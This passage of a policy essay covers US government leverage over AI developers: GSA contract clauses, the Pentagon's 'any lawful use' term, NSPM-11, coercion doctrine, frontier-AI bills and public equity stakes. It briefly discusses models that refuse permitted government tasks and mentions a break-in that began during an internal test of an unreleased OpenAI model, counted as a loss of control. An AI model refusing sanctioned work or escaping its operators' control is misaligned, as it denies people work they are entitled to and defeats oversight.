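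The reliability argument changes somewhat when a model runs inside a closed network. A developer can close an ordinary commercial account in moments, but it has much less control over a copy on a classified network that its own staff may be unable to reach. The likelier problems there are that the model refuses a task because the developer trained it to, or that the vendor stops supplying new versions.

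Civilian agencies can buy through the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing office. GSA maintains a catalogue called the Multiple Award Schedule, which lists vendors whose prices and terms it has already negotiated. An agency can order from the catalogue without negotiating a new contract. GSA added Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to the catalogue in August 2025.

GSA also arranged offers for the whole government under its OneGov programme. OpenAI and Anthropic each charged $1, Google charged 47 cents per agency, and xAI followed in September at 42 cents. The companies set these low prices to gain users and future business. Ordinary terms have begun to replace the introductory ones. In October 2026, MeriTalk reported, GSA replaced the introductory per-user pricing for Claude with charges based on consumption, at a 40% discount. This expanded GSA's deal with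 Anthropic eight months after Trump had told every agency to stop using the company's technology, and while the Pentagon was still fighting it in court.

### The all-lawful-uses term

Hegseth signed his strategy memo and two others on 9 January 2026 and followed them with a speech on 12 January, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). He wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". The under secretary for acquisition had 180 days, until 8 July, to add standard "any lawful use" language to all the department's contracts for AI services.

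The memo binds Pentagon officials. The term applies to a company only if the company signs a contract that contains it. Anthropic refused to sign one in February.

An all-lawful-uses term lets the customer use a model for anything the law allows, rather than only what the vendor's policy allows, as under an ordinary commercial licence. A vendor that wants an exception must persuade the Pentagon to write one in. But the term covers only what the customer may do with the model, so a vendor could accept it and still deliver a model that declines some requests. The Pentagon would need further terms to rule that out.

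In the same paragraph, Hegseth barred models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers. He gave officials 90 days to create benchmarks for objectivity and made these a main criterion for purchases. The department was asking vendors to remove their own values from their models while setting its own standard for what the models should say. This is harder to defend as a buyer's freedom to use what it has bought, because it affects how the developer trains the model.

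### From the order on "woke AI" to a contract clause

The idea came from Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which Trump issued in July 2025. It requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles". A model must answer factual questions truthfully and indicate uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. It must also be neutral and nonpartisan, and not slant its answers towards "ideological dogmas", for which the order's example is diversity, equity and inclusion. The order applies only to what agencies buy, so developers can still sell partisan chatbots to the public.

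In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, the president's budget office, told agencies how to apply the order. Its memo, M-26-04, requires agencies to obtain documents from vendors, such as the acceptable-use policy and a summary of how the developer built and tested the model. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the memo also directed agencies to revise their procurement policies. Like the order, the memo binds agencies, and vendors meet its requirements when they bid.

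GSA then turned the guidance into contract language, publishing a draft clause on 6 March 2026, a revision on 17 June and a final version on 28 September. This process can turn a president's preference about chatbots into a duty on a private company without a vote in Congress. In *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements*, lawyers at Gibson Dunn described the March draft as part of a wider effort to use contract terms to influence how companies design and govern AI systems. A developer could make a separate version for the government, but if that costs too much, its other customers may get the government's version too.

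The clause shrank considerably before it became final, as a comparison of the March text of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) with Crowell & Moring's summary of the June draft shows. The table draws on Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) and FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* for the final version.

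| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts covered | Any contract for AI capabilities | Those in which a language model processes government data | Those in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data directly |
| Government's licence | Any lawful government purpose | The purposes and scope of the contract | Apparently as in June |
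| Neutrality | Both principles, with diversity, equity and inclusion named as a dogma | Both principles, without that example | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
| Suspending a model | Until the vendor fixes performance problems | Until the vendor fixes performance problems | At any time |
| Vendor's liability for shutdown costs after termination for cause | No cap | A cap, and only after written notice and a chance to fix the problem | A cap of 25% of the affected order |

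Vendors and civil-society groups pushed for most of these changes. The contractors' association PSC (2026) welcomed the narrower licence, and the defence software company Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, said the retreat on neutrality reflected "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually" (Will 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*).

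Some of the neutrality policy survives. Trump's order still binds the agencies, and the government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said that phrase could mean very different things to different people. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, also a digital rights group, told Will that officials could also read the duty of objectivity broadly to coerce a vendor. But he thought the pared-back version left less room for political abuse.

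MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that the final clause has applied since 19 October to contracts from new GSA solicitations, and that contracting officers may add it to older ones. GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, a departure from its normal regulations that serves as policy until the agency withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking. The clause binds the company that signs the contract, which must pass many of the duties on to subcontractors that handle government data. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) points out that this company may be responsible for a model it doesn't control. The clause does not govern contracts that the Pentagon negotiates itself.

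### What a firm with a use restriction would give up

Suppose a developer bans customers from using its model to compile profiles of named people from their social media posts. An immigration agency wants such profiles of visa applicants and orders the model through GSA under the March draft. Assume the work is lawful.

The developer's ban loses its legal force as soon as the contract begins, because the clause prevails over any conflicting policy or commercial terms. The agency gets an irrevocable licence to use the system for any lawful government purpose until the contract ends, so the developer couldn't suspend the account over the profiles. A use restriction is also very hard to police. The developer's staff may look at government data only when strictly necessary to provide the service or respond to an incident, so they probably wouldn't learn about the profiles.

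The developer may also have to change its product. Under the draft, the system "must not refuse" to produce an output or analysis because of the vendor's discretionary policies, so the developer would have to remove a software filter that blocks profiling. But GSA added that the developer would not have to retrain the model or alter its weights. If the developer had trained the model to decline such requests, the agency might pay for a system that still declines them, and the draft does not make clear whether the vendor would be in breach.

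The developer keeps ownership of its base model. It also has one way to restore its ban on profiling. The draft's last paragraph lets the agency and the contractor revise the licence terms for a particular order if both agree, and an agency that badly wanted the model could accept the ban. If the developer sells through a reseller, however, the reseller signs the contract and is responsible for the developer's compliance, so the developer may have no direct part in that negotiation.

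Under the June draft, the licence for the same sale would cover only the purposes and scope of work in the contract or order. The agency would have to list the profiling there, where the developer could see it and decline the sale. An order for summarising letters from the public would give the agency no right to profile anyone. Mondaq lists three changes that GSA made to the intellectual property terms after June, none of which loosens this limit. The final clause still overrides a vendor's conflicting terms of service, as the law firm Wiley confirms in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). A developer therefore can't sell a model for a stated task and then cite its general policy to refuse that task, but it no longer has to approve every lawful use in advance.

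GSA thus dropped the broad permission from the purchases it manages, though Hegseth had ordered it for the Pentagon's purchases. This weakens any claim that a government cannot operate under narrower licences. Supporters of the broad permission can reply that an office can plan its uses of a chatbot in a way that an army at war cannot.

### The June 2026 memorandum

On 5 June, Trump extended the Pentagon's position to all agencies with a national security role, including the intelligence agencies. His memorandum, NSPM-11, replaced a Biden memorandum on the same subject. It binds the Pentagon and those agencies, and it applies to companies through their contracts with them.

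The all-lawful-uses term covers what agencies are permitted to do with an AI system, but Trump's main instruction to buyers is about technical control. Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that missions depend on. A company also may not materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. For instance, a vendor could not keep a remote off-switch or quietly install a stricter filter.

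Requiring approval for substantial changes addresses the fear of losing a tool in mid-operation more directly than Hegseth's term does. But a developer that discovers a dangerous flaw may have to wait for approval before making a substantial repair, and officials who want each new model within 30 days will have many such changes to approve. Trump also asks for reliable, controllable systems and rigorous testing, so agencies have grounds for taking their time. He does not explain how they should reconcile this with Hegseth's deadline.

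Trump also told the agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with his policy. This includes work the companies do as subcontractors. An agency head may grant a waiver of up to a year if national security makes the relationship necessary, but must report it to two of the president's advisers within 30 days.

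### Whether the government could simply buy elsewhere

Critics of this camp point out that a customer who dislikes a seller's terms can go to another seller. If one developer won't allow its model in autonomous weapons, the Pentagon can buy from a rival that will, without needing to control the first. The refusal then looks like an ordinary business decision, and the accountability argument is much weaker because elected officials still decide what the military does.

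The camp answers that there are only a few sellers, since the American armed forces won't entrust operations to a Chinese model. If three of the five main American firms adopted the same restriction, a handful of executives would in effect be setting military policy. Changing suppliers also takes time, because officials must authorise the new model on each network and staff must rebuild their tools around it. Rival models are not always interchangeable either, since one may be far ahead at finding software flaws, as Anthropic's Mythos Preview seemed to be.

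So far the Pentagon has found other sellers fairly easily. It announced classified-network agreements with them only nine weeks after the break with Anthropic. The administration is also trying to make switching easier, which would reduce its need for any one developer's consent. Hegseth's memo requires modular systems, so that programme managers can replace one component without rebuilding the rest. Trump, who blames his predecessors for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors", gave agencies 120 days to revise their procurement so that they can quickly bring in models from several companies.

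Scarcity remains a fair reason for the Pentagon to bargain hard, and the waivers in the June memorandum suggest that the White House expects to need some companies whose conduct it dislikes. But scarcity is a much weaker reason to punish a company for declining a sale. The rule on a "pattern of conduct" comes close to doing so, because an agency could end a company's successful work because of its behaviour elsewhere. Trump did not define a pattern, so a developer cannot tell from the memorandum how many sales it could refuse before losing its other contracts.

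## The case for published rules instead of case-by-case decisions

People who want published rules are troubled by situations in which a developer can't tell which refusals will lose it other contracts. They want officials to write down their requirements for AI firms, apply them to every firm and defend them before a judge. Supporters include the legal scholars Kevin Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein, and Dean Ball, who wrote Trump's AI Action Plan. Free-speech groups such as the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) and the Cato Institute agree, as do many software trade associations. They disagree about how much to regulate, but they object to favouring a single firm as well as to punishing one.

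### The trouble with unwritten rules

A company can read a regulation, comment on the draft and sue if the agency has exceeded its powers. If an official phones with a request, the company has no text to challenge, and its rivals can't find out whether they would get the same treatment. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) made this argument in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, after Trump called off the signing of an order on voluntary model reviews about three hours before the ceremony. They considered the order very mild, and argued that cancelling it left in place what Ball has called an "opaque and essentially lawless" alternative, in which the government gets access to models through back channels and sets the terms case by case.

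Case-by-case decisions favor companies with access to officials. If policy depends on whom the president spoke to last, a company may gain more from hiring someone he listens to than from improving its safeguards. According to The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026), the June export restrictions on Anthropic followed a security warning from Amazon's chief executive to the Treasury secretary. Amazon's concern may have been justified, but few companies can take such a concern to a cabinet member, and a published procedure would at least have specified how Anthropic could respond.

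Discretion also lets officials punish critics without admitting it. An adviser to several frontier labs told Politico that industry representatives were "walking on eggshells", because a company that lobbied too hard for clarity might be put under export controls. The adviser spoke anonymously and the industry has an interest in complaining, so this is weak evidence of retaliation, though it is better evidence that companies fear it, and that fear is enough to keep a company quiet.

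Frazier and Rozenshtein think the government should settle its procedure beforehand because new models will pose dangers that no rule foresaw. Officials could cite the same dangers as a reason to decide case by case, but the two expect that without a settled procedure the White House will improvise under heavy political pressure and probably overreach. Saif Khan, who advised the Commerce Department under Biden, thought this had already happened by late June, complaining that the administration had hired no experts and had imposed "an almost complete moratorium on new releases". Any such moratorium was short, since the Commerce Department lifted its restrictions on Anthropic's models on 30 June. Ball called the government's concerns entirely legitimate and its response a likely overreaction. He was about to start a job at OpenAI, which had just limited a launch under government pressure.

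### When persuasion becomes coercion

The First Amendment allows officials to criticise and argue with a company, but not to suppress speech by threatening whoever carries it. The Supreme Court drew this line in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). Rhode Island had set up a commission to protect young people from obscene books. The commission couldn't ban anything, but it sent distributors lists of titles it found objectionable, thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. Police officers followed up with visits. One distributor stopped selling the listed books, and the publishers sued. The Court held that the commission's conduct was unconstitutional censorship, because people do not lightly ignore an official's "thinly veiled threats" of prosecution.

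*NRA v. Vullo* (2024) applied the same principle to a regulator. The National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, had privately offered to go easier on the insurance market Lloyd's if it stopped insuring gun groups. The American Civil Liberties Union, which disagrees with the NRA about guns, represented it, and FIRE filed a brief on its side. All nine justices agreed that such an offer, if Vullo made it, would violate the First Amendment. They looked at four things:

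- the official's choice of words and tone;
- whether the official had regulatory power over the listener;
- whether the listener took the words as a threat;
- whether the official mentioned adverse consequences.

None of the four tests is decisive on its own. A commerce secretary who can restrict a company's exports would easily meet the second, so a polite request from the secretary may put more pressure on the company than an angry one from a senator.

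*Murthy v. Missouri*, decided a few weeks later, shows why such cases are hard to prove. Two states and five social media users claimed that Biden administration officials had pushed platforms into removing posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Court ruled against them, 6 to 3, without deciding whether the officials had coerced the platforms. It held that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring the case, because they had not shown that the officials caused the removals or would probably cause more. The platforms had their own reasons to moderate posts and had begun doing so before the officials got involved.

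An AI user would face the same difficulty. OpenAI limited the June launch of its Sol model to roughly 20 government-approved partners. A researcher who wanted access and sued the government would have to show that OpenAI would otherwise have granted it. The government could answer that developers also restrict powerful models voluntarily, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in April. OpenAI could more easily prove that the government caused the restriction, but it would be suing officials who will review its next model.

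The doctrine has other limits. It protects expression, so it may not apply when an official asks a company to fix a security flaw before release to prevent a break-in, even if the fix affects the model's output. Damages are also hard to get. In 2025 an appeals court held that Vullo was immune from the NRA's claim because the law had not been clear enough when she acted. A California judge ruled for Anthropic on free-speech grounds, but Anthropic had unusually good evidence because Trump and Hegseth had announced their measures in public. A company has much less evidence to bring to court when an official makes demands only in private calls.

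### Limits on officials, or duties on companies

If courts can't easily police informal pressure, Congress could restrict it directly, for instance by making agencies disclose what they ask of AI firms. A draft bill released in June 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, took a small step in that direction by calling for a study of jawboning of AI firms, with recommendations for legislation (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). Someone whose main worry is free speech has good reason to want only limits of this kind, because an agency that can delay a model's release has one more way to threaten firms.

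Other critics of discretion want Congress to put duties on the companies too. OpenAI asked for this in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a paper it published the day Trump signed his order on voluntary model submissions. According to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*, OpenAI proposed a binding national framework that would require CAISI to test the most powerful models before release and would include independent audits and whistleblower protections. It argued that democratic governments, not individual companies, should make decisions about AI safety.

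The proposal leaves open how testing and liability would work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a testing requirement has force only if CAISI has enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. It also questions OpenAI's plan for a new industry of private assessors, since the government might be able to test about five labs faster and more independently itself. OpenAI states the principle that companies should be liable for severe harms but does not develop a standard that a court could apply.

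In May, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures from Trump's movement also urged the president to make testing mandatory, out of what Frazier and Rozenshtein describe as deep suspicion of Silicon Valley. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, reaches the same position for a different reason. In MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*, he argues that the companies have a collective action problem. A developer that takes more time over safety falls behind those that don't, so even well-meaning executives will find a voluntary promise hard to keep. A duty that binds every competitor removes that disadvantage, at least within the country that imposes it.

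The trade associations mostly want predictability. Paul Lekas of the Software and Information Industry Association told Politico that the industry wanted to avoid "a one-off license process" for each release. The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA) is more concerned with replacing state laws. It estimates that overriding them would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster AI adoption.

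### Three bills in Congress

Obernolte and Trahan turned the safety part of their draft into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in July. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the bill sorts companies by size. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on the model's capabilities and risks when deploying it, and must tell the government about critical safety incidents. A developer that has also had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI in the past three years must publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for a yearly audit. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending must also hire an independent verification organisation, a private body that the Commerce Department licenses to judge whether the company is controlling its risks.

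The commerce secretary could suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning roughly a present danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order. After that, the developer could go to court. Congress would receive every order.

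This is close to what critics of discretion ask for, since the secretary keeps an emergency power but must give reasons and meet deadlines. The bill also makes this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. But an official who gave a different ground, such as keeping a technology from foreign rivals, could still try to use export law.

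Schiff introduced his MONITOR Act on 3 December, as Targeted News Service reported. Two weeks earlier, Representatives Sara Jacobs (Democrat), Celeste Maloy (Republican) and Don Beyer (Democrat) had published an outline of a third bill, the SAFE AI Act. The table sets out the three proposals, using Trahan's summary of the July bill, the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) and an analysis by the newsletter Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

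| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A new under secretary of commerce writes the rules and licenses private verifiers; the commerce secretary issues emergency orders | A regulator in the Commerce Department | A regulator in the Commerce Department, with government evaluators inside companies |
| What is mandatory | Risk reports and incident reports; for larger firms, safety frameworks, audits and outside verification | Government approval before the release of an advanced model | Safety frameworks, incident reports and more transparency; possibly limits on how fast capabilities grow |
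| Penalties | Up to $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order | The government can block a dangerous model | Civil penalties, emergency orders, and liability for unintended acts of models against third parties |
| Effect on state law | July text bars new state duties on the same subjects; November revision keeps stronger state laws | Keeps stronger state laws | Keeps stronger state laws |
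| Status in December 2026 | In House committees since 23 July; sponsor released a revised summary on 19 November | Introduced in the Senate on 3 December | Outline and discussion draft |

People who otherwise want the same federal statute disagree about how it should affect state law. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the June draft the best federal framework that had been proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws. Trahan's November revision makes the FRONTIER Act a minimum standard that states could exceed but not fall below. This favors Bullock's side of the argument and denies the trade associations much of what they hoped to gain.

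None of the bills removes discretion. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier has to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and two honest verifiers could easily disagree. The MONITOR Act's approval process would give officials more power over a release than Trump's voluntary review does. A company could contest a refusal more easily than pressure over the phone, but a hostile administration would also have much more power to misuse.

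### Whether Congress will act

A bill can't restrain anyone unless it passes. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Obernolte called it "a frustratingly slow process". Congress can draft quickly, and *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the FRONTIER Act took only seven weeks to go from discussion draft to introduced bill. But any bill not passed by 3 January 2027 dies with the present Congress, and its sponsors must start again.

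Democrats will then control both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives them at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to join. Trump has bristled at anything that might slow the industry, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Without his signature, supporters of a statute would need two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto, which means winning over 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives if every member votes.

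The states have moved faster. Tam notes in *United States*, a guide for developers, that California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028. Published rules for frontier firms are already in force in America, though they can't stop a federal official from pressuring a firm informally.

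### Whether rules can keep up with the models

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected to a proposed three-year ban on state AI rules because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The same objection applies to any federal statute that fixes technical details, because AI changes quickly. The FRONTIER Act's drafters tried to avoid this problem by letting verifiers choose their methods. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, likes the bill because competing verifiers can improve their tests and the government can revoke a verifier's licence when its work fails. The under secretary would also have to review the rules for safety frameworks at least once a year.

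The threshold is less flexible because the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lets the under secretary raise the 10²⁶ figure but not lower it. If developers learn to train equally dangerous models with less computing power, those models will fall outside the act until Congress amends it.

Written rules can even fail to cover the event that prompted them. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a rival bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Their bill covers systems that a company offers to others and incidents outside structured testing. But the break-in began during an internal test of an unreleased OpenAI model, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would probably cover such an incident better, because it counts any loss of control over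 a frontier model as an incident and applies to a company's internal use.

### Whether mandatory review favours the largest firms

The Decoder suspects that OpenAI's proposal serves its business as well as safety, since a compulsory review would favor rich companies and might shut cheap Chinese models out of the American market. The FRONTIER Act's size thresholds address most of this concern, because a company that has spent a billion dollars on AI can afford an auditor. The thresholds are too lenient in one respect, since the audit applies only to developers that meet both the revenue and the spending threshold. A lab that had spent $20 billion and sold nothing would be exempt, even though it might be training a very dangerous model.

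Approval before release is harder on small firms, since a start-up with one product could run short of cash during a two-month wait. Representative Josh Gottheimer's proposed American AI Security Act would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a model, with one possible 30-day extension, and would let the developer go ahead if the agency missed the deadline (MeriTalk, *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*). The deadline would protect start-ups from a slow agency, but an understaffed agency would let models through without a full review. The agency could face several reviews at once, since Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute has counted six releases in one three-month period.

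Large firms may also use their influence to weaken the rules. In October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) found the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, and thought it might make it legally harder than it is now to prevent a dangerous release. Lawmaking is more open than a call to the president, but the companies with the best access to the president can also afford the most lobbyists in Congress.

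## The case for public shares and compulsory supply

Even a strict statute would leave the frontier firms' profits with their shareholders, and would usually let executives choose whom to supply. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Steve Bannon, from the other end of politics, both want the public to own half of every large AI company. Trump and several of his officials have considered much smaller stakes. Hegseth has focused on supply, and in February 2026 he threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. Public ownership and compulsory supply are separate ideas, and a person could reasonably support the first while opposing the second.

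### Why the public might be owed a share

In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Sen. Bernie Sanders argues that AI companies built their products from other people's work, including "the collective knowledge of humanity" and the creative work of tens of millions of people. Federal agencies also paid for decades of the computer science behind today's models. On this view, the public invested early in AI but received no stock.

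Drug companies and internet firms also built on public research, and the government collects its return from them through taxes. The 21% federal tax on corporate profits already works rather like a non-voting share. But a company that spends everything it earns on new data centres can pay little tax while its value grows to a trillion dollars and its owners get rich. A public stake would capture part of that growth, which is probably the best reason to prefer shares to a higher tax rate.

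The public also carries much of the risk. Workers may lose their jobs, and Washington might have to rescue a failing developer on which the military relied. Shares would pay the public some compensation, though they wouldn't prevent any of this. If AI shifts income from wages to profits, people who own no stock will fall behind. OpenAI accepted a version of this argument in an April 2026 paper, which proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" to give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. OpenAI also had a business motive for winning public support. NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants* cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives.

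The argument for compulsory supply rests on national security. A government at war can conscript its citizens, so it seems odd that a software company can refuse to supply it. Congress took this view of steel and aircraft makers in 1950, and supporters see no reason to treat AI companies differently when their models can find flaws in an enemy's networks.

### A share of chip sales

The mildest form of public claim is a cut of one product's sales, which brings in money but no say over the company. In August 2025 Trump announced that the government would take 15% of Nvidia's revenue from selling its H20 AI chip in China (Ruwitch, 2025, *Trump says Nvidia will hand the U.S. 15%*). Its rival AMD made a similar deal, and both companies would get export licences in return. Nvidia had expected to sell about $7.1 billion of H20s in a single quarter that year, so the government's cut would have been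 about $1.1 billion (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025).

The legal basis for the payment was weak. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and in 1998 the Supreme Court struck down even a "user fee" on cargo leaving American ports (Washington Examiner, *Trump administration pay-to-play tactics on AI chip sales to China?*). The Export Control Reform Act also bans fees for considering a licence application. The Cato Institute thinks the constitutional objection is weaker for chips that go to China from factories abroad, since nobody exports them from an American state, but the ban on fees applies to those chips too. White House spokesperson Karoline Leavitt said the legality was "still being ironed out" (Tom's Hardware). Later that month, Nvidia's finance chief noted that the government had published no regulation requiring the payment, and the company warned investors that such a request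 might expose it to lawsuits (Fortune, 2025).

Officials then found a more legally defensible way to charge for the more powerful H200, which Trump cleared for approved Chinese customers in December 2025. The chips come from Taiwan to the United States for a security review, and the government charges a 25% tariff when they arrive. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* identifies Section 232 of a 1962 trade law as the legal basis for the tariff. Section 232 lets a president adjust imports that threaten national security, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that this power covers licence fees on imports. The ruling helps the administration, but a judge might still ask whether a tariff on goods only passing through the country is really a charge for the export licence.

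Nvidia has little reason to bring that case, because keeping most of the revenue is better for it than getting none. Lawfare suggests other possible plaintiffs, including rival chipmakers and American customers whose orders arrive late because of Chinese demand.

The income is also unreliable. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, according to The Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. A 25% tariff on that whole amount would raise $600 million, but the tariff applies to the chips' import value, which may be lower. By mid-November Nvidia had stopped shipping them. Beijing was restricting imports, and about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong.

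### The Intel stake

On 22 August 2025, the US government agreed to buy 433.3 million Intel shares at $20.47 each, or 9.9% of the chipmaker, for $8.9 billion. Trump funded the purchase with subsidies Intel was already due: $5.7 billion in grants under the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories, and $3.2 billion from a programme to make secure chips for the Pentagon.

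Under the terms in Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), its filing to the stock market regulator, the government has no seat on the board and must vote its shares as the board recommends, except on a few matters such as proposals that would break the agreement or damage Intel's relationship with the government. It also received warrants, which give it the right to buy about another 5% of Intel at a fixed price of $20 a share. It can use them only if Intel gives up majority ownership of its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies.

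On paper, then, the largest shareholder has less freedom to vote than someone with a single share, but a president can influence a company in other ways. Days after calling for Intel's chief executive to resign, Trump, by his own account, told him "I think you should pay us 10% of your company" (Fortune, 2025).

The investment in Intel has done very well so far. The stake peaked at $61 billion and later fell to about $41 billion, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. This is the best evidence that taxpayers can gain from such deals, but it comes from one stock during a boom in chip shares. Intel also warned investors that Congress, a court or a later administration could decide that the deal was unauthorised.

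Officials would struggle to repeat the deal with an AI developer, because they have no large grants to convert. If the Pentagon had exchanged an entire $200 million contract for stock in a company worth $1 trillion, it would have received a 0.02% stake.

### The talks of June 2026

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a public stake to Trump in early 2025. NOTUS reported in June 2026 that senior officials had held preliminary talks with AI companies about the idea. On 5 June Trump told reporters he had discussed a partnership with the industry's executives. This surprised some of the leading firms, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk* (2026). NOTUS's source said Anthropic was not in such talks.

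Supporters of the idea wanted quite different things. The table combines accounts from NOTUS, Semafor, Sanders's office, and Hill and Menke's *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*. A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund.

| Proposer | Share | How the government would get it | Who would benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | 5% of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI | Companies would give it | Citizens, through a fund that spends itself down |
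| Scott Bessent, Treasury secretary | Not settled | Companies would give it | Holders of Trump Accounts, which are investment accounts for children |
| Howard Lutnick, commerce secretary | Not settled | Companies would give it | The public, through a sovereign wealth fund |
| Bernie Sanders | 50% of each large AI company | A one-time tax, paid in stock | Everyone in America, through yearly payments and later public services |
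| Steve Bannon | 50% | By force of law | Citizens directly |

Hill and Menke value the 5% in Altman's plan at about $800 billion, or roughly $2,350 for each American. They consider both his plan and Sanders's far too small for the country's needs, and would prefer a permanent fund that spends only its returns.

The talks produced no deal. Executives at Microsoft and Meta were unenthusiastic, Semafor reported, and Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, called the idea a "head-scratcher". The export restrictions on Anthropic that month then further strained relations with the industry. In early July, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) covered a report that OpenAI had discussed giving the government a 5% stake. When *TIME* asked Trump in late September why the government did not take shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, he said "I might" (Stan, 2026, *Trump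 says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). By December he was privately raising the idea of a stake in Nvidia instead. He had told CNBC in November that he would have "loved" one but worried about legal problems such as insider-trading charges.

### Half the company, or all of it

Sanders introduced his bill on 18 June. It would apply to any company with $200 million in annual AI sales, including those that reach that level later, Newsday reported. A company with other businesses would have to split off its AI business, so the public would get half of Google's AI operation, for example, but none of its advertising business. Seven commissioners would vote the public's shares and could block decisions they thought would hurt Americans. The president would nominate them from a list drawn up by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them.

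Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and that a 5% annual dividend would pay everyone more than $1,000 a year. The arithmetic is right, but AI companies generally pay no such dividends. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that he expected none "in any normal sense for a very long time". The fund would probably have to sell shares to make the payments, which would make it hard to keep control of the companies. If it sold 5% of its holding every year, its half of each company would shrink to about 30% within ten years, and it could no longer block decisions alone.

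The threshold would also give a start-up about to reach $200 million in sales a strong reason to stop growing or move abroad. The bill had no cosponsors when Sanders introduced it, according to Fortune (2026).

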